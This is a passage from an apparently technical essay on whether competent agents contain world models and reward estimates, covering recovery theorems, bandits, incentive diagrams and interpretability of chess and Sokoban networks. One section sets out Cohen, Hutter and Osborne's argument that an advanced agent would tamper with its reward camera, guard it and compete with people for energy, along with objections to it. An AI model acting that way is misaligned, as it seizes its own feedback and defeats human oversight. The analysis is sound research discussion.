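As the observer raises k from 0, an optimal agent switches from right to left at k = 7, so the estimate is 7/10, or 0.7. In general, the switch comes at the median number of successes, which is never more than one away from the average. The observer needs to see only the agent's first action for each value of k, not the ten attempts. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition function.

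The agent doesn't have to be optimal for this to work. At k = 7, the worse side of the bet has 62% of the better side's chance of success, and the gap is wider for every other k. So any agent with a failure rate below about 0.38 has to switch at the same point.

### How accurate the recovered model is

A goal with ten attempts has a depth of 21, because it consists of the first press and then two items for each attempt (pressing right in cell 2, and landing or not landing in cell 3). If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

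$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For P = 0.5 and n = 101, which allows 50 attempts, the error is at most 0.071 if δ is 0 and at most 0.075 if δ is 0.1. Even a very unreliable agent reveals a good model if it can handle long enough goals. With δ at 0.9, the bound falls from 0.22 at depth 101 to 0.022 at depth 10,001. These are worst-case bounds. For nearly optimal agents, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n plus 1/n.

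Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.01, the error bound at depth 101 is 0.014, which is larger than P, so a competent agent may treat the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with short horizons or high failure rates need only a sparse model that covers common transitions.

An optimal policy for one reward function reveals at most n log m bits about its environment. This limit does not apply to a goal-conditioned policy, which makes a separate set of choices for each goal. The proof needs only one goal for each combination of transition and k.

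The goals need to involve more than one step. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is optimal for every goal of the form "be in one of these states after your next action", and prove that its policy does not constrain any individual transition probability. Asked to get from cell 2 to cell 3 in one step, the agent presses right whether this works 70% or 99% of the time. Its choice shows at most that no other action is more likely to work. Any such choices would also be optimal in an environment where all actions have the same effects, and there the probability of any given transition could be anything from 0 to 1.

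The researchers tested the recovery procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, then applied a simplified version of the procedure to the agents' choices. At depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Because these agents learned an explicit transition model and planned with it, the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from choices, but not that agents built without a model acquire one.

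Even a perfect transition function doesn't answer every question about the environment. For example, a machine might have two buttons and a lamp that lights half the time, whichever button the agent presses. A hidden coin toss might decide whether the lamp lights, or it might decide which button lights it. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases. But if the agent presses the left button and the lamp lights, pressing the right button instead would have lit it only in the first case. Nayebi uses a formal version of this example to show that competence at such goals isn't enough to determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

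### Agents that act at random

Many trained policies choose their actions partly at random, and an agent that does this can avoid committing to either side of a bet. If it tosses a fair coin for its first press, it succeeds half the time whatever k is, so its failure rate is never more than 0.5, and it reveals nothing about the slippery floor. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that for any δ below 0.5, the observer can still recover the transition probabilities, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

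Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. The goals above have many alternatives, since seven successes in ten attempts can come in 120 orders. His goals have only two, such as a run of successes or a run of failures. With the slippery floor, the probability is 0.343 for three successes in a row, 0.24 for four in a row, and 0.3 for a single failure. An optimal agent therefore prefers three successes to one failure, and one failure to four successes. These two choices show that the unknown probability of success is between 0.68 and 0.72.

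Both theorems require the agent to do reasonably well at every goal they cover. Nayebi replaces this with a limit on the agent's average regret, so it can do badly at some goals if it does well at most. His proof rests on a lemma about a bet with two sides, whose chances of success add up to 1. The margin m is the distance between either chance and one half, w is the probability that the agent picks the worse side, and regret is the shortfall as a fraction of the best possible success rate. Then

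$$\text{regret} = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

With a margin of 0.3, the two sides succeed with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the agent picks the worse side with probability w, its regret is (0.6 / 0.8)w, or 0.75w. A regret of 0.05 therefore means that it picks the worse side with a probability of 0.05 / 0.75, or about 0.067. With a margin of 0.01, the same regret would allow it to pick the worse side every time, but this would lower its probability of success by only 0.02.

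Averaging over all the bets gives an upper bound on the average error of the recovered transition model. If the average regret is 0.05 and only bets with a margin of at least 0.3 count as informative, the bound is about 2/√N + 0.067, where N is the number of attempts in each goal. Longer goals shrink only the first term. So under Nayebi's weaker assumption, an agent with a fixed average regret need not reveal an arbitrarily accurate model, however long its goals are.

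### Agents that cannot see the whole state

Richens and colleagues left open what happens when the agent sees only part of the state. Cifuentes proves that recovery still works, even if all states look the same to the agent, because his goals refer to the true states. An agent in a dark corridor can press buttons at random until it has pressed right in cell 2 ten times, and it may achieve the goal without being able to tell. But it still has to know how slippery the floor is to choose the better side of the bet at the start. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, and every cell looked the same, it could be optimal without knowing anything about the corridor, as Cifuentes acknowledges.

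In Nayebi's setup, an agent that has seen some history bets on whether a certain event will follow if it carries out a certain series of actions. To have low average regret, it must bet correctly on most questions that are not close to even. But if one answer is nearly always right, an agent can do well by always giving it. Nayebi therefore assumes that each answer is clearly right on a substantial share of the questions, which excludes the constant policies that undermine the good regulator theorem.

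Even perfect betting does not reveal the agent's probabilities. If a door will open with a probability of either 0.6 or 0.9, the right bet is "open" in both cases. The observer can learn more by offering a lottery with a known chance of winning as the alternative, much as Amin and Singh used lotteries to measure rewards. If the lottery wins 75% of the time, an optimal agent takes it when the door's probability of opening is 0.6 and bets on the door when it is 0.9. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, this bound is 0.0225, so the root-mean-square error is at most 0.15.

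Nayebi's theorem about memory concerns histories that end in the same observation but require different actions. Suppose a lamp at the entrance to a corridor shows red or green, and the agent then walks through cells that all look alike and bets on whether the door at the far end will open. The door opens with probability 0.8 if the lamp was red and 0.2 if it was green. An agent whose memory merges the two histories must bet the same way after both, so it wins half the time on average across the two colours. An agent that remembers the colour wins 80% of the time, so the regret from merging is 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 0.375.

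The general bound multiplies this figure by how often merging matters. Let q be the share of cases, each consisting of a pair of histories and a question, in which the agent merges the histories although the right answers differ with a margin of at least m. Then

$$\text{average regret} \ge q \cdot \frac{2m}{1+2m}.$$

With a margin of 0.3, an agent whose average regret is 0.05 can merge histories in at most 0.05 / 0.375, or about 13%, of such cases.

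The lamp could also indicate a lasting condition, such as whether food is scarce, that changes the right answer to many questions. The agent's memory would then have to track that condition. Nayebi compares such memories to emotions, which also influence behaviour across many tasks, but he does not claim that the agent feels anything.

The theorem specifies which histories an agent must tell apart, but not how to store the difference, and it allows the agent to remember more than it needs. Nayebi proves that two agents with vanishing regret have the same memory, up to a relabelling of its states, but only if neither keeps unnecessary distinctions.

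### Recovering the environment from Q-values

So far the observer has used only the agent's choices. If the agent stores Q-values, the observer may need far fewer goals. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, start from the equation that links the Q-values for a goal g to the transition probabilities:

$$Q(s,a,g) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s',g) + \gamma V(s',g)\big].$$

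Reinforcement learning normally looks for values that satisfy this equation in a given environment. Letcher and colleagues' method, P-learning, instead looks for transition probabilities that satisfy it, given the values, the policy and the reward functions.

The original corridor shows how this can work with a single goal. The expression in square brackets is 0.6561 for arriving in cell 1, 0.729 for cell 2, 0.81 for cell 3, 0.9 for cell 4 and 1 for the goal. The Q-value for going left from cell 3 is 0.729, so that move must lead to cell 2. An observer who knows the rewards, the discount factor and that each move has only one possible outcome can use the eight Q-values in this way to work out where every move leads. The Q-maximiser therefore encodes a complete map of the corridor, although it only uses its Q-values to compare the two moves available in its current cell.

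This fails if two states have the same value, as when two maze cells are equally far from the goal. It also fails if an action can have several outcomes. A Q-value of 0.729 could mean that the agent always arrives in cell 2, or that it arrives in cell 3 about 47% of the time and in cell 1 otherwise. Each additional goal supplies another equation. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite environment, one typical goal is enough if every action has a fixed outcome, but the observer generally needs at least as many goals as states if outcomes are random.

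Their experiments used agents that learn values and have no explicit model, which makes them a better test of hidden knowledge than the experiment by Richens and colleagues. In a grid world with four rooms, they recovered an almost perfect model of the environment from one goal when moves were reliable, from 4 goals when wind disturbed them, and from 20 goals when the agent sometimes teleported. They also trained agents to move a simulated robot arm to different positions, and recovered an accurate model from four goals. New policies trained entirely inside that model were nearly optimal at reaching particular speeds, although the original agents had been trained only to reach positions. The original agents' values therefore contained enough information for the new task. However, a separate algorithm extracted the model and trained the new policies, so the result does not show that the original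 agents could have used this information themselves.

### Does a recoverable model count as contained?

Richens and colleagues say in their title that general agents "contain" world models, but they make clear that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes one, not that the agent uses it. In this field, "world model" can mean only that a model can be recovered from the policy, so the theorem doesn't settle whether the agent also represents its environment.

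The word "contain" has some justification, because the recovery procedure is the same for every agent and environment that meets the assumptions, and its only input is the policy. The information about the environment must therefore come from the agent. Other methods train a separate program, called a probe, to read the model from a network's internal activity, and the probe may itself learn part of the model. The recovery procedure can even recover a mistaken model. If an agent wrongly treats the slippery floor as a fair coin and chooses accordingly, it will switch sides at k = 5, and the observer will obtain 0.5.

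But a lookup table can pass the same test. Suppose an agent answers the observer's questions about the slippery floor from a table with one entry for each k from 0 to 10. The first seven entries are "right" and the last four are "left". The observer can recover 0.7 by counting the "right" entries, but the agent only looks up one entry at a time, and no single entry represents the probability. Another agent could give the same answers by storing the number 7 and comparing it with k. That agent does represent how slippery the floor is, though only roughly.

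A table is practical only for a small set of goals. Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no agent could store an answer for each. Storing one probability per transition and calculating answers from those probabilities takes far less space. An internal model is therefore a plausible way to handle many goals, but none of these theorems proves it is the only compact way.

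An experimenter could distinguish the two agents by changing what they store. Replacing the number 7 with 5 changes the answers for both k = 5 and k = 6, while changing one entry in the table changes only one answer. Richens and colleagues warn that this kind of test can be circular, because expecting an agent to adapt its behaviour consistently to the change already assumes that it has a causal model. The warning applies if the experimenter assumes this consistency, but it has less force if the experiment could also find that the answers don't change together.

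### The goal comes from outside

These theorems are about the dynamics of the environment and the agent's history, not reward. Richens and colleagues' environment has no reward function, and an observer works out whether the agent succeeded or failed. The agents in Letcher and colleagues' experiments represent return, but only because the researchers chose agents that learn Q-values.

A goal-conditioned agent must respond to the description of its goal. If it is asked to go to cell 1 and then to cell 4, it must act differently, so some of its internal state must differ between the two requests. An observer could translate each description into a reward function, such as one that gives a reward of 1 for reaching cell 4. But the agent need not store this function, because the description arrives with each request and is of no use once the request changes.

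It doesn't always need a return estimate either. The agent that compares k with 7 chooses the better side of a bet without calculating either side's chance of success, which would be that side's expected return if success gave a reward of 1. The repair robot has a harder problem, because it must weigh a difficult repair against the search for an engineer. Estimating the two chances of success would be a natural way to decide, but the theorem doesn't require it.

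Competence at many goals is not evidence that an agent values reward either. Suppose engineers reinstall the lever that writes a 1 into the reward signal, and count the signal as part of the state. "Make the signal read 1" is then one more goal that someone can give the agent. A competent agent pulls the lever when given that goal, and walks to cell 4 when asked to go there instead. It must have learned what the lever does, but if it pulled the lever forever whatever its goal, it would fail at most goals and so would not meet the theorem's assumption.

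All of this depends on someone telling the agent its goal. An agent that has to find out which end of the corridor gives reward must learn from the rewards it receives, and may have to remember them.

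## Tasks in which the reward must be discovered

If the corridor's goal switches ends between episodes and nothing else reveals where it is, rewards are the agent's only evidence about which way to go. The usual model for such problems is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines in which each choice is a pull of one arm. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, the AI researchers Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter write that the problem dates to 1933, when the pathologist William Thompson wondered how to divide a series of patients between two untested treatments to cure as many as possible.

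### A bandit with two arms

Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In world 1, arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and arm B with probability 0.2. In world 2, the probabilities are swapped. The world never changes, but the agent doesn't know which one it is in.

A reward on A is four times as likely in world 1 as in world 2, and so is a failure on B. A failure on A and a reward on B are four times as likely in world 2. The agent can therefore keep a count k that starts at 0, adding 1 for a reward on A or a failure on B and subtracting 1 otherwise. Each addition multiplies the odds of world 1 by four, so

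$$P(\text{world 1} \mid \text{history}) = \frac{4^k}{4^k + 1}.$$

| k | Probability of world 1 | Expected payoff of A | Expected payoff of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.765 | 0.235 |

Both arms provide equally good evidence about the world, so the agent loses nothing by always pulling the one that looks better. An optimal policy pulls A when k is positive, B when k is negative, and either when k is 0.

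If the agent starts with A, it must pull A again after a reward and switch to B after a failure. These two histories contain the same action and differ only in the reward, so an optimal policy must track reward here, which it did not have to do in the original corridor. A policy that ignores reward earns 0.5 per pull on average, while an optimal policy averages 0.68 on its second pull and gets closer to 0.8 as the evidence accumulates.

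The agent needs little memory for the first three pulls, because staying after a reward and switching after a failure is optimal. If A gives a reward twice and then fails, k is 1, so the fourth pull should be A, but this rule switches to B. On average, the rule earns 0.68 on the fourth pull, compared with 0.74 for an optimal policy.

The agent must also distinguish between some histories for which the best arm is currently the same. It should pull A whether k is 1 or 3, but after two failures on A, the counts would be −1 and 1, and the best arm would differ. An agent with at least three pulls left must therefore remember whether k is 1 or 3. This is an instance of the requirement in Nayebi's memory theorem, applied to past rewards.

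The agent doesn't have to store either arm's expected return, since the sign of k is enough. The count rises with A's expected payoff, but it is more accurate to describe it as representing the evidence about which arm is better, rather than as a rough return estimate. If the two probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, the same counter and rule would still be optimal, but A's expected payoff at k = 1 would be 0.82 instead of 0.68.

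A third option can make the agent's choice depend on expected return. Suppose that before the last pull, a screen shows a guaranteed payment that the agent can take instead of pulling. At k = 1 the agent should accept anything above 0.68, and at k = 2 anything above 0.765. These thresholds are expected payoffs. If the offer can be any amount, no finite list of offers and answers covers every case, so the agent needs the thresholds in some form to choose correctly.

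### When the agent's beliefs are part of the state

A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process extends this reasoning to problems with many states. The agent has prior probabilities for the possible transitions and rewards, and updates them as it acts. If b stands for its current beliefs, the Bellman equation becomes

$$V(s,b) = \max_a \sum_{r,\,s'} P(r, s' \mid s, a, b)\,\big[r + \gamma V(s', b')\big],$$

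where b′ is the belief after the agent has seen the reward r and the next state s′. This is an ordinary decision process whose states are pairs of a physical state and a belief. Reward now has two roles in the equation. It adds to the return, and it changes the belief on which later choices depend.

An optimal agent may therefore accept a lower immediate expected reward to learn which arm is better. Suppose arm B always gives a reward of 0.5, while arm A gives a reward of 1 with a probability of either 0.8 or 0.1, which are equally likely. A gives 0.45 on average, so an agent with one pull left should choose B. With ten pulls left, always choosing B earns 5. If the agent instead tries A once, then stays with A if it gives a reward and switches to B if it doesn't, it earns 5.85 on average.

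The belief b is a mathematical summary, and an agent may need to store only a few numbers to act on it. If each arm gives a reward of 1 or 0 with its own unknown probability, the counts of successes and failures on each arm are enough.

### Networks that learn to use rewards

Engineers can produce such agents through meta-learning, without programming any of this. In each episode, the network faces a new task from some family and receives its previous action and reward as input. Training changes the weights to improve performance across the family. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the network can adapt to a new task only through its memory.

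Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared recurrent networks trained in this way with Bayes-optimal agents, which do as well as possible given how likely each task is. They used ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, all simple enough for them to calculate the optimal solution. After training, the networks' predictions and rewards almost matched those of the optimal agents.

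To compare the agents' internal states, they gave both the same history and trained a small model to translate one's state into the other's. They then checked whether the translated state led to the same output. Translation worked well from the network to the optimal agent but not always in reverse, probably because the network's state retains unnecessary information. For example, an optimal predictor of coin tosses is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but the network's state may differ between the two.

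In the bandit tasks, even the states of untrained networks could match closely. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that an untrained recurrent network gives almost every history its own state, so its memory in effect records the whole history. Finding the counts in a network's memory is therefore weak evidence that the network uses them. The agreement in outputs is better evidence, though it comes from small tasks where training reached the optimum.

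Bayes-optimal agents are indifferent to risk. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) modified meta-training to produce agents that were sensitive to risk, or that acted differently when they recognised that they lacked knowledge. Meta-training therefore produces Bayes-optimal agents only if the training objective rewards Bayes-optimal behaviour.

Transformers can adapt in a similar way by using the past actions and rewards in their input, or context, which researchers call in-context reinforcement learning. In one version, the decision-pretrained transformer, the model is given a list of pulls and their rewards and learns to predict the best arm. It is trained to predict correctly rather than to earn reward, so the rewards in its context serve only as evidence about which arm is best.

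In theory, with unlimited data and a sufficiently powerful model, such a transformer performs posterior sampling. For a bandit, this is Thompson sampling, which draws a possible world at random according to its current probability and then pulls the best arm for that world. This method is good but not optimal. At k = 1 in the two-world bandit, it pulls B 20% of the time, while an optimal policy always pulls A.

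Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested whether trained models meet two conditions that any posterior sampler must satisfy. First, contexts containing equivalent evidence should lead to the same choices. In the two-world bandit, for instance, the order of the results doesn't affect k. Second, an agent's current probabilities should equal the average it predicts for its future ones. At k = 1, the probability of world 1 is 0.8. The next pull raises it to 0.941 with probability 0.68 and otherwise lowers it to 0.5, for an average of 0.8.

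The researchers tested the decision-pretrained transformer and two variants that also predict rewards. To test the first condition, they sorted the results by reward or replaced each arm's rewards with noisy values that had the same average. All three models failed every one of these tests, and the two variants failed nearly all the tests of the second condition. When the researchers changed the design so that order did not matter, the models still failed the remaining tests. Each test used 5,000 samples, enough to detect very small deviations, so the results show that the deviations are systematic but not that they are large. One variant still performed almost as well as Thompson sampling in bandits with normally distributed rewards. A model can therefore use past rewards well without reducing them to the exact counts that a Bayesian would keep.

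### A graphical test

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) developed a general method for finding which variables an optimal policy may have to respond to. Their causal influence diagrams show the agent's decision, its utility (the quantity it maximises) and other relevant variables, with arrows from causes to effects. An arrow from a variable to the decision means that the agent observes that variable before choosing.

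A policy responds to a variable if setting the variable to a different value would change the decision in at least some circumstances. The variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. The graphical test has two steps:

1. Delete the arrow from any observation that can't provide useful information about the utility, given the decision and the agent's other observations.
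2. Check whether a path of arrows still leads from the variable to the decision.

If no path remains, no model with that diagram creates a response incentive. If a path remains, at least one such model does, but others may not.

In the two-world bandit, suppose the first pull is always A and the agent chooses only the second. The world affects both payoffs, and the agent sees the first payoff before it chooses. The first payoff is informative about the second, so the arrow from the first payoff to the decision stays in the diagram. The world therefore also has a path to the decision, through the first payoff. Both the world and the first payoff in fact have response incentives, although the agent never sees the world directly.

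If a sign tells the agent which world it is in, the first reward adds no information about the world, and the test deletes its arrow. The agent can then act optimally without using past rewards. The diagram alone can't show whether the evidence would change the best choice. If A gave a reward with probability 0.8 in world 1 and 0.7 in world 2, and B gave one with probability 0.2 in both, the diagram would be the same, but the agent should always choose A.

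Everitt and colleagues illustrate the test with a university that predicts applicants' grades. In their example, race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the student's grades. The predictor's inputs include school and gender but not race. Race still has a response incentive because it influences the prediction through the school. Gender has none because it is unrelated to grades. The method covers one decision at a time, though that decision can be the choice of a whole policy.

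### A broken reward channel

A response incentive shows that reward is useful as evidence, but it doesn't show that the agent wants reward. Suppose the bandit's arms drop tokens into a locked box, and the designer wants as many tokens as possible. The agent can't see into the box, but its reward signal is a display that shows 1 when a token drops and 0 when it doesn't. An agent that wants tokens and treats the display as evidence of them will keep the same count and pull the same arm as an agent that wants high readings, as long as the display works.

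Now suppose an engineer wires the display backwards, and both agents know it. The first agent reverses its updates, so that a 0 on A counts in A's favour. It settles on the arm that drops more tokens and sees mostly 0s. The second settles on the other arm and sees mostly 1s. Both still learn from the readings, but the first learns which arm drops more tokens and the second learns which arm shows more 1s. If neither knew about the wiring, both would choose the arm that drops fewer tokens, and their behaviour would not reveal which of them wanted tokens. Experiments on language models' beliefs about their graders rely on the same kind of separation.

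The engineer could also repair the display and add a switch that permanently fixes it at 1. Like the corridor's lever, the switch would attract only the agent that wants high readings. The other agent has a reason to leave the switch alone, because without the display's evidence it would collect only 0.5 tokens per pull.

Everitt and colleagues have a separate concept for the second agent's motive, the instrumental control incentive. A diagram allows this incentive on a variable if a path runs from the decision through the variable to the utility. The display is on such a path if the utility is the reading itself, but not if the utility is the number of tokens and the reading comes after the last decision. The analysis takes the utility as given, so it can't show which of the two agents training would produce.

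### Would an advanced agent take control of its reward?

Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that a sufficiently capable agent would behave like the second one. Cohen and Hutter explain the argument in The Conversation using the example of a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera is pointed at the number, and the agent's reward is whatever number the camera records.

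All the agent's past rewards fit both the hypothesis that reward depends on the number on the box and the hypothesis that it depends on the number the camera sees. The agent can test which is right by showing the camera a different number on paper. Its reward is then the number on the paper, which rules out the first hypothesis. From then on, it tries to maximise the number the camera sees. It can always use more energy to protect the camera from damage or human interference, so Cohen and Hutter expect it to end up competing with people for all available energy.

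The experiment can be worthwhile even if the agent thinks the camera hypothesis is unlikely. Suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.6 per step, controlling the camera would yield 1, and the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 1%. The experiment then has an expected gain of 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 for every later step. If the agent loses one step's reward of 0.6 by running it, the expected gain makes up for that loss after 150 steps.

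Cohen lists and defends the paper's six assumptions in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay he wrote soon afterwards. The first four mainly concern whether an agent would try to control its reward, and the last two whether it would succeed.

| Assumption | Cohen's view of how it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a human | Unlikely, since many tasks, such as therapy, depend on this |
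| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | Its training keeps it close to imitating people |
| It has no strong built-in bias towards the intended goal over the physical process that delivers reward | It has only ever encountered a small world, such as a chessboard |
| It can test the two hypotheses at little cost | It cares only about the near future, or has stopped learning |
| If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | The designers seal the agent and its operator in a box for the whole episode |
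| A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one if winning is possible | Very unlikely, since he regards this as part of what "dangerously advanced" means |

The main objection is that an agent that isn't trying to get reward has no reason to investigate where reward comes from. This is close to Turner's argument that reward need not become what an agent wants. Cohen accepts that an agent could earn a lot of reward in chess just by trying to win. But he says that if an agent were repeatedly given unfamiliar video games and played each one 50 times, it could succeed only by finding out what produces reward and then doing it, which he considers deliberate reward optimisation. Once an agent had learned this strategy, he argues, it would try it in other settings too.

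The objectors replied that an agent could start with expectations about what counts as success and update them for each game, as people do. Cohen sees no difference between this and optimising reward if reward is the measure of success. In the bandit, both kinds of agent make the same choices as long as the display works. But the argument's conclusion is about what happens when the agent can interfere with the display, where the two kinds behave differently. Cohen is right that some tasks can't be done well without learning from reward, but it doesn't follow that an agent trained on them will prefer a high reading to the thing it measures.

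His case is stronger if the training tasks include a way to interfere. If the agent can reach the switch and training continues to count the readings, an agent that found the best policy for the reward signal would use the switch, whether or not it wanted the readings for their own sake. An agent that never had access to a switch in training could be optimal there and still either use or ignore the first one it encountered.

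A commenter on Cohen's essay similarly objected that a monk may realise that narcotics would feel more rewarding than meditation, but refuse them because he also realises they would change his goals. Likewise, an agent could form the camera hypothesis and decline to test it. This challenges the assumption that an agent that understands how reward arises will pursue it. Cohen's argument concerns agents that plan to maximise reward from the start, and for them this assumption needs no further justification.

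Designers might also change what the agent takes reward to mean. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* describes "uninfluenceable" learning processes, which the agent can't manipulate and which resemble Bayesian updating about a fixed fact. Such an agent would treat the piece of paper in front of the camera as a false reading rather than an improvement in the world. Cohen argues in his essay that any such design would require the designers to specify what the agent's observations reveal about the state of the world, and he doubts that they know enough to do this. An agent that has to work it out for itself will again have to consider the hypothesis that its goal is to control the signal.

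## What has been found inside trained networks

Engineers don't choose what a trained network stores, so researchers have to examine its activations to find out whether it plans or estimates return. Activations are the numbers a network's neurons produce while processing an input. A network represents something if its activations carry the information and the network uses it, and researchers test these two conditions with different methods.

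### Reading activations and changing them

To test whether a network's activations contain information about some fact, researchers train a probe to predict the fact from them. If the probe works on new inputs, the fact is decodable, but the network may not use it, as with the corridor agent's disconnected display. A probe may also learn to work out the fact itself, so researchers often train a second probe on the raw input, or on an untrained copy of the network, and compare the two.

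To test whether a network uses the information in its activations, researchers change the activations and see what happens to the output. Ablation sets them to zero. Activation patching replaces them with the same network's activations on a different input. Steering adds or subtracts a vector (a list of numbers, one per neuron) that corresponds to a concept.

These tests are more convincing when the predicted change is specific. For example, editing one of the Q-maximiser's entries reverses its move in a single cell. A general failure after removing a part is less convincing, because a missing part can stop a machine from working for many reasons.

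### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through future positions. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network takes a single position and outputs a probability for every legal move. Leela's developers had trained it to imitate the results of searches by an earlier model, so whether games were won influenced it only indirectly.

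The researchers wanted positions that are hard to judge without looking ahead. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In a typical puzzle, the player sacrifices a piece, the opponent captures it, and the player's follow-up move wins. If Leela looks ahead, information about the follow-up should affect its choice of the first move.

Leela keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so Jenner and colleagues could patch one square at a time. They made a small change to each puzzle, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then copied one square's activations from the altered puzzle into a run on the original.

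In layer 10 of 15, patching the square where the follow-up would land reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the other squares, not counting the altered square and the first move's destination, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

They also found that one of Leela's 360 attention heads, which move information between squares, often moves this information from the follow-up's destination to the first move's destination. Setting the connection between those two squares to zero cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. A probe could predict the follow-up move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a randomly initialised copy of the network.

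In these puzzles, the follow-up move is decodable and Leela uses it. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they did not test whether it compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that Leela considers alternative lines and can process information about board states up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position.

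Look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines "forgotten" puzzles, where the correct move emerges in the network's middle layers but another move has replaced it by the final layer. It argues that look-ahead still operates in these puzzles but that learned preferences for other moves override it. So a state that a network uses in some situations may not control its behaviour in others.

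Also in 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained a chess network of similar strength that plays without a search program. The phrase "chess without search", sometimes used for this work, refers only to the program around the network. Jenner and colleagues point out that such a network may have learned to look ahead internally.

A planned move specifies what would happen next, not how good that would be, so it is not a return estimate. Leela's developers did build in a separate output that estimates the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. This output shares most of its layers with the one that chooses moves, but the patching experiments don't show whether the choice of move depends on the estimate.

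### Plans in a box-pushing agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. A careless push can make it unsolvable, so planning helps. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a recurrent network that learns Sokoban by reinforcement learning, without a model of the game or a search program. Taufeeque and colleagues later found that DRC performs better when it has extra time to compute before moving, as one would expect from an agent that plans.

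Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC agent trained for 250 million steps on levels with four boxes. The agent's memory holds 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers, and the network updates them three times per move. The researchers trained probes to predict from a square's 32 numbers whether and from which direction the agent would next step onto that square, and in which direction it would next push a box off it.

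These probes did far better than probes given only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and some changed after an obvious route turned out to be blocked. When the researchers held the agent still for its first five steps, the routes became more accurate as the network continued to update.

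To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They tried to steer it onto the long route by adding the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and a vector for the direction of the long route at its start. As a control, they repeated this with random vectors of similar size. They tested the agent's own route in 200 levels and the route of a box in another 200.

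| Runs in which the agent solved the level by the long route | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors sometimes worked too, probably because disturbing the short route can be enough to cause a detour, but the probe vectors worked much more often. The decoded plans also changed along with the behaviour. The agent therefore represents its future moves and uses them to act. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in another type of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

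These plans concern squares, moves and boxes. The agent has to judge whether a plan is good, but it could do this by checking whether each box can reach a target, without estimating return. In this respect it may resemble the lamp planner. The main experiments did not test for a return estimate, so the agent may also have one.

An earlier study of a maze network raises the same issue. In 2023, Ulisse Mini and colleagues examined a network that had learned to guide a mouse to a piece of cheese. They found 11 channels (groups of neurons laid out like a map of the maze) that tracked where the cheese was. By editing these channels, they could partly control where the mouse went, even when there was no cheese at the location they chose.

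The channels are better described as representing the cheese than the location of reward, even though the mouse had earned its reward by reaching the cheese. The network's only input was a picture of the maze, so if the engineers had stopped training and made the cheese worth −1, the channels would have responded to the picture exactly as before.

### Expected success in language models

A language model being trained on mathematics problems might receive a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The value of a half-finished answer is then the probability that the model will complete it correctly.

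Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for signals of this probability. They trained a probe on one layer at a time, then removed the probe's least important inputs. The probe still worked about as well with less than 1% of the layer's neurons. They call these "value neurons".

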